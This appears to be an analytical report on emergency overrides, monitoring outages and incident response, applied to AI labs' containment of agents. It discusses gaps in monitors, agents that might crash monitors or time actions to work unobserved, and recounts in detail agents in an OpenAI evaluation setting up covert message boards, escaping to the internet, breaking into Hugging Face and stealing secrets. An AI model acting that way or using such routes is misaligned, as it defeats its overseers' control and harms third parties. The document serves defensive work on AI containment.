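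The substitutes also made it easier to postpone repairs. Federal officials believed they couldn't make the contractor repair a fault as long as it had identified the fault and put a compensatory measure in place. One official said a site could leave equipment broken because of the cost, which would make the substitute permanent. Managers received a daily list of faulty equipment, but nobody worked out the combined effect of the faults. Within a day of the break-in, the site reclassified its cameras as critical.

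The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Security Improvements at the Y-12 National Security Complex* (2015) followed up on a 2004 recommendation that the department manage its security and access systems together. The audit found that Y-12 had spent more than $50 million on upgrades and still had no comprehensive way to do this, according to *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades*, an article by the watchdog group POGO.

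The NRC's June 2026 proposal would forbid using a compensatory measure in place of a timely repair, which would have helped at Y-12. But this provision covers sites with moderate amounts of nuclear material, and the proposed text for power reactors has no equivalent.

An AI lab can easily make Y-12's mistake when an automatic monitor fails and staff offer to read agent transcripts instead. Suppose the monitor checked 10,000 actions an hour and the available staff can read 200. To keep the same protection, the lab has to slow its agents to about 200 actions an hour, or 2% of normal, and even that assumes people spot trouble as well as the monitor did. If the agents keep running at full speed, 98% of their actions go unchecked, even though the log lists a substitute for the monitor. The manual review also needs an end time, after which the agents stop if nobody has repaired the monitor.

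### Break-glass access

In software, break-glass access lets someone skip the usual approval, with a record for others to review afterwards. It is named after the glass that people break to reach a fire alarm or an emergency key.

Hospitals need an override because they can't predict who will treat whom. A records system usually gives doctors and nurses access based on role and department. If an unconscious patient arrives in the emergency room, a doctor who has never treated them may need to see their allergies immediately. The doctor gives a reason, the system opens the record, and somebody can check later whether the reason was genuine. The hospital accepts that some staff will look at records they shouldn't, because refusing access could kill a patient.

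In *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, Røstad and Edsberg (2006) analysed access logs from a Norwegian hospital records system that made extensive use of exceptions to its access controls. Over one month, staff used exceptions to access just over half of the patients' records. Røstad and Edsberg concluded that this kind of access was too frequent and widespread to count as exceptional.

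Staff probably used the exception to do their jobs, because the normal permissions didn't fit the way patients moved between departments. The finding doesn't show that half of these accesses were improper. *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems*, a Norwegian doctoral thesis, points to one likely reason for the poor fit. Researchers had proposed many access models for healthcare but had published little about what hospitals actually required.

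Frequent use still defeats the purpose of the review. If a hospital sees five emergency accesses in a week, a manager can ask about each one. If it sees thousands, the manager will struggle to tell a nurse looking up a neighbour's record from a nurse covering an unfamiliar ward. The data are twenty years old and from one system, so they don't establish the rate at hospitals today, let alone at AI labs. But a lab can count its own emergency accesses. If engineers use the emergency route every week to restart the same service, they need a narrow permanent permission for that job.

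Companies use break-glass accounts to get into their computer systems, typically when the normal login service is down. *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (2020), a book by Google engineers, recommends monitoring every use of this access, testing it regularly and limiting it to the team responsible for keeping the service running. For some network controls, it recommends allowing emergency access only from certain rooms with extra physical security.

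The book also describes how a recovery at Google went wrong. In September 2012 the company told its staff that the wifi password on its commuter buses had changed. Thousands of them tried to look it up in an internal password manager built for a small group of system administrators. The traffic overwhelmed the main copy of the service and then its backup.

An on-call engineer in New York tried to restart the password manager, but this required a smart card, and the cards were in safes at other offices. A colleague in Australia couldn't open the safe there because its combination was stored in the password manager. Another colleague, in California, had memorised the combination of a different safe and got a card out, but it didn't seem to work. The Australians then drilled their safe open, which took an hour, and their cards failed too. After another hour, the engineers realised that the card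 had been in the reader the wrong way round.

Google's security measures worked as designed and no attacker was involved, but the credential needed to repair the password manager depended on the password manager itself. The team also had little practice, because the service hadn't had an outage in its five years. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, revised its emergency procedures after outages in late 2025 exposed similar dependencies.

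A lab can find a dependency like this by switching off its login service in a test and checking whether two people can still get an emergency credential. The test should also cover the chat system, the phone directory and the door to the room with the safe. A printed copy of the instructions costs almost nothing, and agents can't search it.

### A rule for an AI lab

These cases suggest three requirements for any override that weakens AI containment. A named human must approve it, the access must expire automatically, and no monitored system must be able to request, approve or hold the emergency credential.

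The human approver has to be named because a shared on-call account leaves no record of who made the decision. A roster can name the approver for each shift and a deputy at another site, so the plan doesn't depend on one person being in the building. The nuclear rule similarly relies on a type of licence holder rather than a particular person. The approver should not be the engineer who wants the access, because somebody who has spent two hours trying to fix a server is badly placed to judge whether another ten minutes without a monitor would matter.

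Emergency access should expire automatically at a set time, rather than end "as soon as conditions permit". Suppose an engineer expects a repair to take 40 minutes. The approver grants access for 60, and after that every server rejects the credential. If the repair overruns, the engineer asks again, and the approver has to consider whether the reasons still hold. The credential should include the expiry time, protected by a digital signature, so that each server can check it against its own clock. If ending the access requires a message from a central login service, an outage of that service could leave the access open.

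When the credential expires, anything the engineer created with it, such as new keys, accounts and running sessions, must expire too. Otherwise an engineer could use a one-hour credential to make a permanent one, perhaps without meaning to. Expiry doesn't guarantee that the original control is working again, so the lab still needs to check it.

Unlike nuclear plants and hospitals, AI containment needs a rule that bars the monitored system from requesting emergency access. An agent that could make such requests could time them for when approval is likely, such as 4 a.m. during an outage, when a tired engineer expects urgent requests and wants to say yes. Even an agent with no malicious intent could do this, because agents already tend to look for other routes when a service they need is down, and an emergency access form would be an obvious one. An agent may still report that a server isn't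 responding, but a person should decide whether the fault justifies lifting a control.

The ban on approval also covers a model that reviews other agents' requests. Such a reviewer may be useful for everyday permissions, but it may share the flaws of the agents it checks, and a wrong answer does the most harm in an emergency. The reviewer could still advise a person to refuse a request.

Keeping agents from holding the credential is hard because coding agents often work on an engineer's own machine, where they can read files and the output of commands. If the engineer pastes an emergency password into that machine, the agent may gain access to it too. A simple solution is to keep a separate laptop for emergencies, with no agents installed and no clipboard or folders shared with other machines.

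This will be inconvenient for a lab that relies on agents to repair its systems. An agent can diagnose the fault and propose a command, which an engineer then reads and types on the other laptop. That is slower, and under pressure the engineer may approve commands without understanding them. Short commands with a narrow effect reduce this risk, and a 300-line script that only the agent understands should wait.

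### When approval costs too much time

One objection to strict approval is that it causes delays in emergencies. The approver may be asleep or on a plane, and people who can't get permission will find a way round the rule. A doctor who has to wait 15 minutes to see a patient's allergies may guess instead, which is why hospitals let staff open records immediately and review the access afterwards.

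This is a strong objection for hospitals and reactors, where waiting can injure people. It is weaker for most AI labs because they can pause their agents while they wait, usually with little loss. Any on-call engineer should be able to pause an agent, revoke its keys or cut its network access without approval, since these actions don't weaken containment. A lab that adopted the nuclear test could seldom justify running agents without a monitor, because pausing them would nearly always be an apparent alternative.

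Some emergencies leave less time to approve an override. For example, an intruder may be copying a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) while the security team lacks the access to stop it, or an agent may be controlling a cooling system that has to keep running. A lab can prepare by approving narrow actions in advance. Managers set the scope and time limit of each action, the substitute control, and the record to be kept. During the emergency, the engineer only has to confirm that the trigger has occurred.

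A lab could approve some overrides in advance, such as switching from a failed log server to one particular backup. It could also let an engineer open a connection to one named software server for 20 minutes if the agents are paused. "Do whatever is necessary to restore service" is too broad to approve in advance because it leaves every decision to the person under the most pressure. Turning off a monitor while agents keep working should still require permission from the approver on duty.

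For cases that nobody foresaw, a lab can keep one break-glass credential that a human can use alone. Using it should immediately alert a second person, who can cancel it. This carries the same risk as the hospital system, so it needs the same limit on how often it is used. If staff use it more than a few times a year, the list of approved actions probably needs extending.

The list itself is sensitive. An agent that knew a failed software server leads to 20 minutes of outbound access would have a reason to make the server fail. Pausing the agents before opening the connection removes most of the benefit of causing a failure, and keeping the list out of folders the agents can search makes the opportunity harder to find.

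## Outages: when monitoring or its supporting services fail

Unlike an override, an outage can remove a control without anyone approving it, and agents may keep working for some time before staff notice.

### What a monitor depends on

Suppose an agent runs a command that copies a file. Software on the same server writes a record of the command, and the network carries that record to a log store. A classifier at another site reads the record and flags it as suspicious. An alert goes to the engineer on call, who logs in, reads the transcript and stops the agent.

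Each of these steps relies on something the agent may not need. A power cut at the classifier's site can stop the classifier without affecting an agent whose servers are in another city. If the network link to the log store fails, records pile up on the agent's server until the software discards them. A full disk at the log store is easier to miss, because the classifier still appears to be running with nothing to read.

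An outage in the identity service, which checks who people are when they log in, can prevent an engineer from logging in to stop an agent. The agent can keep working in the meantime because it already holds a token that may be valid for hours. The agent will also carry on if the engineer is asleep with their phone on silent, even if every other part of the system works.

### Customers who went round the filter

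About a fifth of websites use Cloudflare, which handles traffic between a site and its visitors and blocks much of the malicious traffic. Its network began failing at 11:20 UTC on 18 November 2025. Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, traced the failure to a change to database permissions and ruled out an attack. The change put duplicate entries into a file Cloudflare uses to detect bots. The file doubled in size, spread to every machine on the network and exceeded a limit in the software that read it.

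Krebs on Security (2025), a news site about computer crime, reported that many customers could not switch away from Cloudflare during the outage, because its control portal was down or because Cloudflare also ran their DNS, the system that translates web names into addresses. Others sent visitors straight to their own servers, which brought their sites back online but without Cloudflare's filtering.

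Aaron Turner of IANS Research, a security advisory firm, estimated that several high-profile sites bypassed Cloudflare during a window of about eight hours. His rough estimate doesn't show how long any single site was exposed. Turner added that attackers could see from public DNS records that a site had lost Cloudflare's protection. Some of the sites may also have left flaws in their own code unfixed because Cloudflare had been blocking the attacks.

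Engineers at an AI lab could face the same temptation. If a broken monitor blocks all work, an engineer with a deadline may move the agents to a server that the monitor doesn't cover. The lab needs to make that move impossible without approval, because otherwise people will bypass its strictest control first.

### An urgent fix on 5 December

Cloudflare's next big outage came 17 days later, lasted 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for about 28% of the company's web traffic. According to Cloudflare (2025), engineers were protecting customers against a critical flaw in React, a toolkit for building websites. Cloudflare's filter had to inspect larger requests, so the engineers began to raise a memory limit gradually across the network.

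An internal testing tool couldn't handle the new limit. Nobody needed the tool at the time, so the engineers switched it off, using a system that sends changes to every server within seconds. The change exposed a bug that had been in the code for years, and the affected sites returned errors.

The engineers had followed a standard procedure and used a kill switch that had worked in earlier incidents, but nobody had applied it to that type of rule before. A lab's control for pausing agents could fail for the same reason. It may work on ordinary coding agents but miss the helpers that another type of agent starts, so staff should test it on every type of agent they run.

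Cloudflare had already planned changes that it believed would have limited the December outage, but it hadn't finished them. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) describes the completed work. Cloudflare now releases most configuration changes gradually and reverses them automatically if something breaks. When a system can't read a new configuration, it keeps the last one that worked, which Cloudflare calls "fail stale". If no working version is available, the system fails open or closed, depending on which is better for that service.

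Cloudflare also revised its emergency ("break-glass") access. It secures its own systems with its own products, so an outage could cut engineers off from the tools they needed for repairs. Previously, only a handful of people had this access, and it covered few tools. Engineers built backup ways to authorise access to 18 key services, and more than 200 staff took part in a drill on 7 April 2026.

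A lab should be careful about copying some of these practices. "Fail stale" suits a monitor's detection rules, because last week's rules are much better than none. But an agent's permission to act shouldn't fail stale, because it would then stay in force throughout the outage. Wider emergency access is also riskier at a lab, because an agent might find the extra credentials.

### Facebook's slow recovery

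Strict security delays repairs when it keeps out the people who have come to make them. In October 2021 a command sent during routine maintenance disconnected Facebook's data centres from one another. Facebook (2021) explained that an audit tool should have blocked the command but had a bug. Facebook's DNS servers were still running, but they were programmed to withdraw from the internet if they couldn't reach the data centres, so nobody outside could find the company's sites. The loss of DNS also broke many of the internal tools engineers use to investigate outages, and the backup network for remote access was down too.

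Facebook sent engineers to the data centres in person. The buildings were hard to enter, and the equipment inside was hard to modify even with physical access. These defences against intruders delayed the repair of the company's own mistake. The engineer who wrote Facebook's account still thought that better day-to-day security was worth a slower recovery from a rare event.

Whether an AI lab should agree depends on what its agents do during the outage. A slow repair mostly wastes computing time if the agents have stopped, but if they are still working, they run unmonitored for every additional hour that engineers spend getting into the building. A lab with very strict controls on access to its machines therefore has an extra reason to make its agents stop when monitoring fails.

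### Urgent patching in November 2026

In November 2026 a series of outages disrupted email, banking and air travel. The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) reported that the causes were still unclear, but that experts and US officials considered hurried security fixes a likely factor. AI tools now find software flaws quickly and cheaply, and companies try to fix the flaws before attackers exploit them. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws that month, nearly 20 times as many as in November 2025. One security executive said emergency patches reach core systems within hours, often without full testing.

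The best evidence for this explanation comes from the US National Security Agency (NSA), which lost an internal network for classified communications on 17 November. The agency said the outage happened during scheduled maintenance. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that the director of national intelligence blamed the patching of flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, after which some systems had not come back up. A source confirmed that account to Matishak (2026) in *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network*, and added that the agency was staggering staff arrivals because logging in put the most strain on the network. *Outage of NSA's classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the network appeared to be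 working again by 20 November.

Microsoft's outage fits the explanation less well. It lasted from 16:20 UTC on 12 November until 16:10 the next day, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026). *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) describes a defect that had been in the gateway servers since a July update. Microsoft had concentrated its load tests on weaker machines, where the problem was less severe. In November, extra traffic arrived while some servers were out of service. Each server that failed passed its load to the next, and within two hours more than 80% were unresponsive. Microsoft hasn't explained the purpose of the July update, so the case is weak evidence about urgent security fixes.

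A Microsoft 365 outage is evidence of how an outage can disable monitoring. Microsoft (2026) listed Defender, its security product, among the affected services. Marie Wilcox of Binalyze said in *Microsoft 365 Outage Set to Ramp up Security Risks to Organizations* (Maundrill, 2026) that many security teams would have lost access to Defender or to alerts sent through Outlook. Binalyze sells tools for investigating incidents, so it has an interest in emphasizing the risk, and Wilcox didn't count the teams. Even so, a lab that relied on Outlook for its monitor's alerts could have missed them for most of a day.

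Companies used to reduce the danger of bad patches by waiting. In *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*, Goldstein (2026) recalled letting other organisations find the problems first, but argued that waiting is now too risky for anyone. That seems too sweeping, because a company can still fix the most dangerous flaws at once and test the other patches properly. In the Straits Times article, a researcher counted 100,000 flaws disclosed in 2026, of which attackers were known to have exploited 1,363, or about 1.4%, though the true number exploited is surely higher.

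An AI lab can also pause the agents on an affected server, install the patch, and confirm that the monitor still works before letting the agents continue. The NSA similarly told website operators to patch the PHP flaws immediately or go offline.

### Counting unwatched actions

AI labs have outages of their own, including one inside OpenAI's research environment. A lab can estimate how much its agents would do unseen during the next one:

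**unwatched actions = agents × actions per minute × unwatched interval in minutes**

If 500 agents each perform 6 actions a minute, a 15-minute monitoring failure would leave 500 × 6 × 15 = 45,000 actions unwatched. An outage as long as Cloudflare's in December would leave 75,000 unwatched, and one as long as Microsoft's would leave about 4.3 million.

Monitoring may fail well before anyone notices and stay down after engineers have fixed the original fault, so the time without monitoring is easy to underestimate. In February 2026, a faulty change at Cloudflare removed some customers' network routes for 50 minutes before engineers stopped it. The outage lasted just over six hours, and Cloudflare spent most of that time restoring the old settings.

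The formula counts actions, most of which will be harmless, and monitors don't check every action even when they are working. One of Anthropic's monitors covered a quarter of the consequential actions by common coding agents. At that rate, a 15-minute outage would remove 11,250 checks, and the other 33,750 actions would have gone unchecked anyway. This comparison understates the risk if an agent can detect an outage and waits for one to do something it would otherwise avoid.

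### Permissions that lapse

A lab can limit how long its agents keep working during an outage. Suppose each agent's permission to act expires after two minutes, and a working monitor renews it every 30 seconds. The server that carries out the agent's commands checks the permission before each one. If the monitor fails, the renewals stop, and within two minutes the server starts refusing new commands. A train's dead man's pedal works the same way, applying the brakes if the driver's foot comes off.

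With this rule, the 500 agents can take at most 500 × 6 × 2 = 6,000 unwatched actions. The total will usually be a little lower, because the monitor will fail between two renewals, but it can't be below 4,500. The total is the same whether the outage lasts 15 minutes or a day, and the rule works even if nobody notices the failure.

The agent must not be able to change the server's check or forge a renewal. The rule must also cover any helpers the agent has started and any commands already running. Otherwise, a large file transfer that starts one second before the permission lapses could continue for hours.

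Renewing permissions should require proof that monitoring works, which a signal that the monitor is switched on doesn't provide. Staff at Y-12, the US weapons site that trespassers entered in 2012, had tested whether a piece of equipment sent a signal but missed that one of its functions had failed. A lab could add a harmless fake violation to the records every minute and renew permissions only if the monitor flags it. This wouldn't show that a person is available to respond. Nobody can confirm their presence every two minutes, but an hourly check-in by the engineer on call is realistic.

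Shorter permissions reduce the number of unwatched actions but cause more unnecessary stops. With a limit of 10 seconds, the agents could take only 500 unwatched actions, but a brief network fault would halt every agent. If that happens several times a day, somebody will probably extend the limit or turn it off. The lab should check how long its ordinary faults last before setting the limit.

### Whether to fail open or closed

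Permissions that lapse make the system fail closed. Cloudflare made the opposite choice for its bot detection, which now fails open if no working configuration is available. Its customers would rather admit some bots than have their sites go down. That is sensible for a shop or a newspaper, but a lab has to weigh different risks.

Stopping the agents is worthwhile when the probability of serious harm, multiplied by its cost, exceeds the cost of stopping. If a stop costs $50,000 and the harm, such as the theft of a model's weights, would cost $100 million, the break-even probability is 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000. This probability should include only the extra risk from letting the agents run without a monitor during the outage, not the risk that would exist anyway.

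The $50,000 is a generous allowance for a short stop. Pausing 500 agents for 15 minutes loses 125 agent-hours, which works out to $400 per agent-hour. If the stop cost only $5,000, the break-even probability would be 1 in 20,000. A 24-hour stop at $400 per agent-hour would cost $4.8 million and raise the break-even probability to 4.8%. But a longer outage also gives the agents more time to do harm, so the higher break-even probability isn't by itself a reason to keep them running.

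The probability is the least reliable number in this calculation, because labs have too few recorded cases to estimate it or to settle a disagreement about it. A manager who puts it at 0.01% expects a loss of $10,000 and keeps the agents running, while a colleague who puts it at 1% expects a loss of $1 million and stops them.

One argument for stopping the agent when monitoring fails doesn't depend on a precise probability. If the system fails open, an agent that crashes the monitor can then work unobserved, which rewards sabotage and makes it more likely. Failing closed removes most of that benefit, because crashing the monitor only gets the agent stopped. The argument is strong for an agent with wide access and much weaker for one that edits documents in a sealed sandbox.

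Failing closed lets anyone who can crash the monitor halt the lab's work. Such a halt is costly but usually recoverable. Pressure from staff is probably the greater danger, because people who lose a morning's work every week to a faulty monitor will demand exemptions from it. A second monitor at another site may cost less than the repeated stops.

The lab can set different outage policies for different agents. An agent without credentials or network access could continue during an outage if a person will review its work before anyone uses it. An agent that can read model weights, change live systems or spend money should stop. Stopping only these higher-risk agents also disrupts less work.

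### Jobs that are dangerous to interrupt

Some jobs are unsafe to halt midway. An agent that stops while moving a database may leave half the records in each place. One that stops while replacing a firewall's rules may have removed the old rules without adding the new ones. Abruptly stopping an agent that controls a cooling system could damage the machines.

The cost of stopping should include the risk of interrupting a job. Suppose halting the database move has a 1% chance of causing a $10 million loss. That adds an expected $100,000 to the $50,000 cost of the stop, which triples the break-even probability to 0.15%. This weakens the case for stopping, though stopping may still be right.

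Engineers can avoid much of this problem by dividing a job into steps that each leave the system in a working state. The agent then finishes its current step and stops. Databases often work this way already, either completing a group of changes or undoing all of them. A cooling system can switch to an ordinary thermostat when the agent stops.

Where neither solution works, an engineer can approve a short extension before the job begins. For example, an agent might get ten more minutes to run a fixed list of commands. At 6 actions a minute, this allows at most 60 extra unwatched actions, all of a known type. The agent must have no say in whether its job qualifies. Otherwise it could keep running by claiming that the job is too dangerous to interrupt.

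### Reviewing the logs later

A lab might prefer to let its agents keep running during an outage and check their logs once the monitor is back. This avoids interrupting the agents' work, and it can work well if the records survive. Wilcox advised security teams to treat the hours of the Microsoft outage as an incident, review logins and account changes, and collect evidence directly from devices instead of the platform that had failed. That advice is harder to apply to agents because they may be able to edit files on the machines where they run. The server should therefore also copy each record to storage that the agent can't alter.

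The volume of records can also make review slow. If staff can read 200 actions an hour, they would need 30 hours to read 6,000 actions and 225 hours to read 45,000. A classifier can do the first sorting much faster, but outages produce a lot of odd behaviour, such as agents repeating failed requests. After Cloudflare's November outage, one company that Turner advised had a huge increase in log volume and was still trying to separate real attacks from noise.

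Staff behaviour during an outage needs review as well. In a list of questions published by Krebs on Security, Nicole Scott of the security company Replica Cyber suggested asking which protections people had bypassed and who approved it, whether anyone had moved work to personal devices or set up new services "just for now", and whether there was a plan to undo these changes. At a lab, a temporary server set up during an outage could give agents a route that no monitor covers.

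Later review, however thorough, is a reasonable substitute for live monitoring only when staff can still reverse whatever the agent might have done. Staff who find a deleted file the next morning can restore it from a backup, and they can replace a stolen key if nobody has used it yet, but they can't recover model weights that have left the network.

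## Incident response and restarting too soon

Reviewing logs after an outage is one part of incident response, the work of dealing with a security failure. Staff detect the problem, decide how serious it is, limit it, repair the damage and restore service.

Suppose a payroll company's server starts sending files to an unknown address the night before payday. A monitor raises an alert, and the engineer on call has to decide whether this is theft or a badly timed backup. If it is theft, the engineer disconnects the server, colleagues fix the flaw that let the thief in, and a manager puts the server back into service.

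At every stage of incident response, keeping the system running is easier than stopping it. Staff who have seen a hundred false alerts may not look closely at the next one. An engineer will have to explain a halt that delays thousands of people's wages, but probably not another hour spent gathering evidence. Disconnecting one server causes fewer complaints than also disconnecting the ten others it can reach. Once staff have found one flaw, they may be tempted to stop looking for a second, and by then customers are asking when the service will be back.

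OpenAI went through these stages twice in the summer of 2026. Its agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI (2026) explained on 21 July that it had switched off the safeguards it uses in its public products, to measure what the models could do without them. The agents were supposed to work separately. They had no direct internet connection, but the internal package server had one. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report.

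| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Left notes for one another on the package server and reached the internet through it | One team noticed both |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the server | Received an alert, traced it to an ExploitGym run and let the run continue |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | Found signs of a break-in and took the server offline |
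| 6–7 July | Started new test runs | Brought a rebuilt server online and resumed the evaluations |
| 8 July | Regained internet access and set up a new message board | Did not notice |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| 19–20 July | Took control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure | Received an alert, stopped the runs and made the connection to Hugging Face |

### The alert on 27 June

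On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to agents probing its internal research network. Responders found that the agents were using the package server to exchange messages and to reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

The monitor had worked and the responders' diagnosis was largely right, but they made the wrong decision. One possible reason is that ExploitGym asks agents to break into software, so an attack can look like a sign that the test is going well. The responders needed to ask whether the agents were attacking the target they had been given. By the time of the decision, the agents had controlled the package server for about a day, and they kept control of it for another week.

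### From outage to restart

The agents sent the package server so much traffic that it became unavailable late on 4 July, which at first looked like an ordinary reliability problem. While recovering the server the next day, engineers found an account and scripts that should not have been there, and opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC. They took the server offline, kept a copy of its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. They had a rebuilt server running by 01:16 on 6 July, less than five and a half hours after opening the incident.

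Much of this work was good. OpenAI blocked the route by which the agents had become administrators, removed a password that many of them shared, and reported the flaw to the software's vendor. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new server failed, which was encouraging but gave little evidence about routes that nobody had tried yet. The evaluations resumed on 7 July, and at 00:06 on 8 July agents reached an outside website again. They then exploited another flaw that neither OpenAI nor the vendor had known about.

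OpenAI conceded in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it had restarted the evaluations before it understood what the message board and the internet access meant for AI containment. In late May, one team had seen an agent use the message board and reach the internet, and the responders on 27 June had also recognised the board. But the leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the board or see why communication between agents mattered.

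The rebuild also unintentionally wiped the board. This briefly disrupted the agents but removed the most obvious evidence from the working system. OpenAI had kept the old server's storage, so the notes were presumably still available to anyone who looked for them before the restart.

### Whether the restart caused the breach

A hasty restart may have let the agents reach the internet again, but the outage did not create the weakness they used. Agents had first reached the internet on 26 May, more than five weeks before the outage. They caused the outage themselves, and while the package server was offline they could not get out through it. The outage did, however, give OpenAI a good opportunity to discover the weakness.

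The restart mattered because the runs that attacked Hugging Face began on or after 7 July. But a longer pause would not have helped if OpenAI had then restarted the same agents with the same server, because the agents would probably have found the unknown flaw a week later.

On 20 July, once OpenAI knew what had happened, it cut most of the research environment's outbound network access and blocked the agents' access to the package server, which it later removed from that environment. If the responders had known on 5 July that agents from separate runs were helping one another get out, they would have had a strong reason to do the same then. They could also have switched on the monitors that read models' written reasoning, which did not cover these evaluations. Either step might not have prevented the breach, since the agents might have found another route. Even so, it is reasonable to say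 that OpenAI restarted too soon, because it had repaired the server without finding out what the agents were trying to do.

Almost all the evidence about the response comes from OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the agents' behaviour but not OpenAI's investigation process or planned remedies. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. Nobody has therefore published an independent account of why the run continued on 27 June or who approved the restart. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out that OpenAI had also left out the prompt it gave the agents.

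### Five and a half hours on 19 July

Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did and announced it on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI's own alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 secrets from a credential store, including some belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool. They also took over a machine outside their sandbox and created an administrator account, which responders deleted about eight hours later.

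OpenAI still didn't know that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. On 20 July it found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked the company to replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to an intrusion into its own systems. Both investigations had also found the same outside storage account.

OpenAI took much longer to stop all use of the models involved than to stop the test. By 23 July its staff had reported that all work with the family of models behind most of the attack had stopped, but on 29 July they found and shut down another version of the model. A lab can't reliably halt a model without a complete list of where it is running.

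The alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came at a weekend, as did most of the attack on Hugging Face. There is no evidence that OpenAI was short of staff on those days, but most companies slow down at weekends and agents don't. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that Hugging Face's systems rated the alerts too low in severity, so nobody connected them during the attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company has improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

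### What the agents left behind

On 19 July, agents from a different internal model found a stolen key and the code for using it, which earlier agents had left on the package server. They used these to gain administrator access again without having to repeat the original break-in.

The key had apparently been on the server since a break-in on 13 July that OpenAI had not noticed, so this was not a case of responders searching for leftovers and missing them. But it shows what to look for in a restoration check, the inspection that confirms every relaxed control is back, and nothing was left behind, before normal work resumes.

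The most urgent problem left after an incident is stolen secrets, especially any that can be used to create new ones. The agents could use the key they stole to create new administrator credentials whenever they wanted, so revoking their existing credentials would not have kept them out. Responders have to replace the key and then confirm that the server rejects everything made with the old one.

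Staff also have to search every place where the agents could write, including temporary storage that engineers rarely look at. During the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. After that many changes, rebuilding a system from a clean copy is usually safer than trying to undo each one. OpenAI started a full rebuild of the affected cluster and its databases. The agents had also stored credentials and files outside the company, in an account on another firm's service. A lab should keep copies of whatever agents leave behind as evidence, in storage that no agent can read, and then delete the originals.

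A model can also retain behaviour it learned during an incident. After the rebuild had cleared the first message board, agents set up another within two days of returning to work. According to OpenAI, the model behind most of the attack had been in training while the first board existed. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dated the start of that training to 11 June and noted that the model could use messages left by earlier models. OpenAI later found that training had reinforced the use of improvised channels between agents. Deleting the messages therefore did not remove the model's tendency to write more.

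A check limited to servers and passwords would have missed this. Before restarting a model that has misbehaved, a lab can run a few copies in a sealed environment with a decoy package server and see whether they try the same thing again. It should also confirm that a monitor covers the work it is about to restart. OpenAI's rebuilt server had better access controls, but nobody had extended the reasoning monitors to the evaluations that used it.

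### How much to know before restarting

A lab can't wait for a complete explanation after every incident. OpenAI published its technical report 37 days after it linked its agents to Hugging Face, and parts of its review were still unfinished. If every strange alert stopped all research for five weeks, staff would soon stop reporting them.

One solution is to restart the lowest-risk work first. A model that summarises documents without network access can return long before one practising cyberattacks. OpenAI did this after the second incident. It approved each type of work separately, with monitoring and limits on network access, and did not automatically clear even its lower-risk cyber evaluations. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold while it ran smaller ones to test its safeguards. The company said the wider effort had been costly and had delayed its research.

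For high-risk work, responders should at least be able to explain how the agents got each kind of access and show that the same behaviour would now raise an alert. OpenAI could not have met that standard on 7 July, because the people in charge did not know about the message board. They might have learned of it by asking other teams whether anybody had seen agents do something like this before. If the explanation is still incomplete, the lab can restart the work without the shared service that the agents misused. Some tests would fail for lack of software, but that is easy to fix later.

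As with emergency access, the engineers doing the repair should not approve the restart alone. Someone who studies the models' behaviour may notice that the agents still have the same reason to try again.

### New rules for stopping and restarting

If responders can't establish within 30 minutes of being paged that one of the most severe alerts is false, OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity. On 27 June responders had already confirmed that the activity was real, so under this rule they would have been expected to pause the run if they had classed the alert as severe enough.

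The company also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging something. Together, the two limits allow about an hour between detection and a pause. On 19 July that would have stopped the agents by about 13:03, before they read the 956 secrets at 14:43. This too assumes that the alert would have counted as one of the most severe. If a monitor or a tired engineer grades an alert one level too low, the rule doesn't apply. The limit also gives people a reason to declare an alert false just before the 30 minutes run out, so the lab should later check a sample of the alerts that staff dismissed.

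A pause requires a way to stop the right agents quickly. OpenAI said in August that it was developing tools to find and halt evaluations across the company by type of work, agent or test. With these tools, responders could stop every ExploitGym run at once, including runs started by teams they didn't know about. The tools are worth protecting, because an agent that could disable them would be much harder to stop.

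OpenAI is also defining who can pause or end the activity during an incident, isolate systems, tell affected outsiders and approve the return to normal. This addresses a real weakness. On 27 June the staff on call "advised" against stopping, which leaves it unclear whether anybody felt responsible for the decision. Separating the power to pause from the power to restart would also let a lab allow many people to pause an activity but very few to restart it.

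OpenAI said that if its current system for monitoring models' reasoning had been running in July, it would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI made the claim after improving the monitor's ability to recognise the kinds of behaviour seen in this incident, and the next incident may involve different behaviour.

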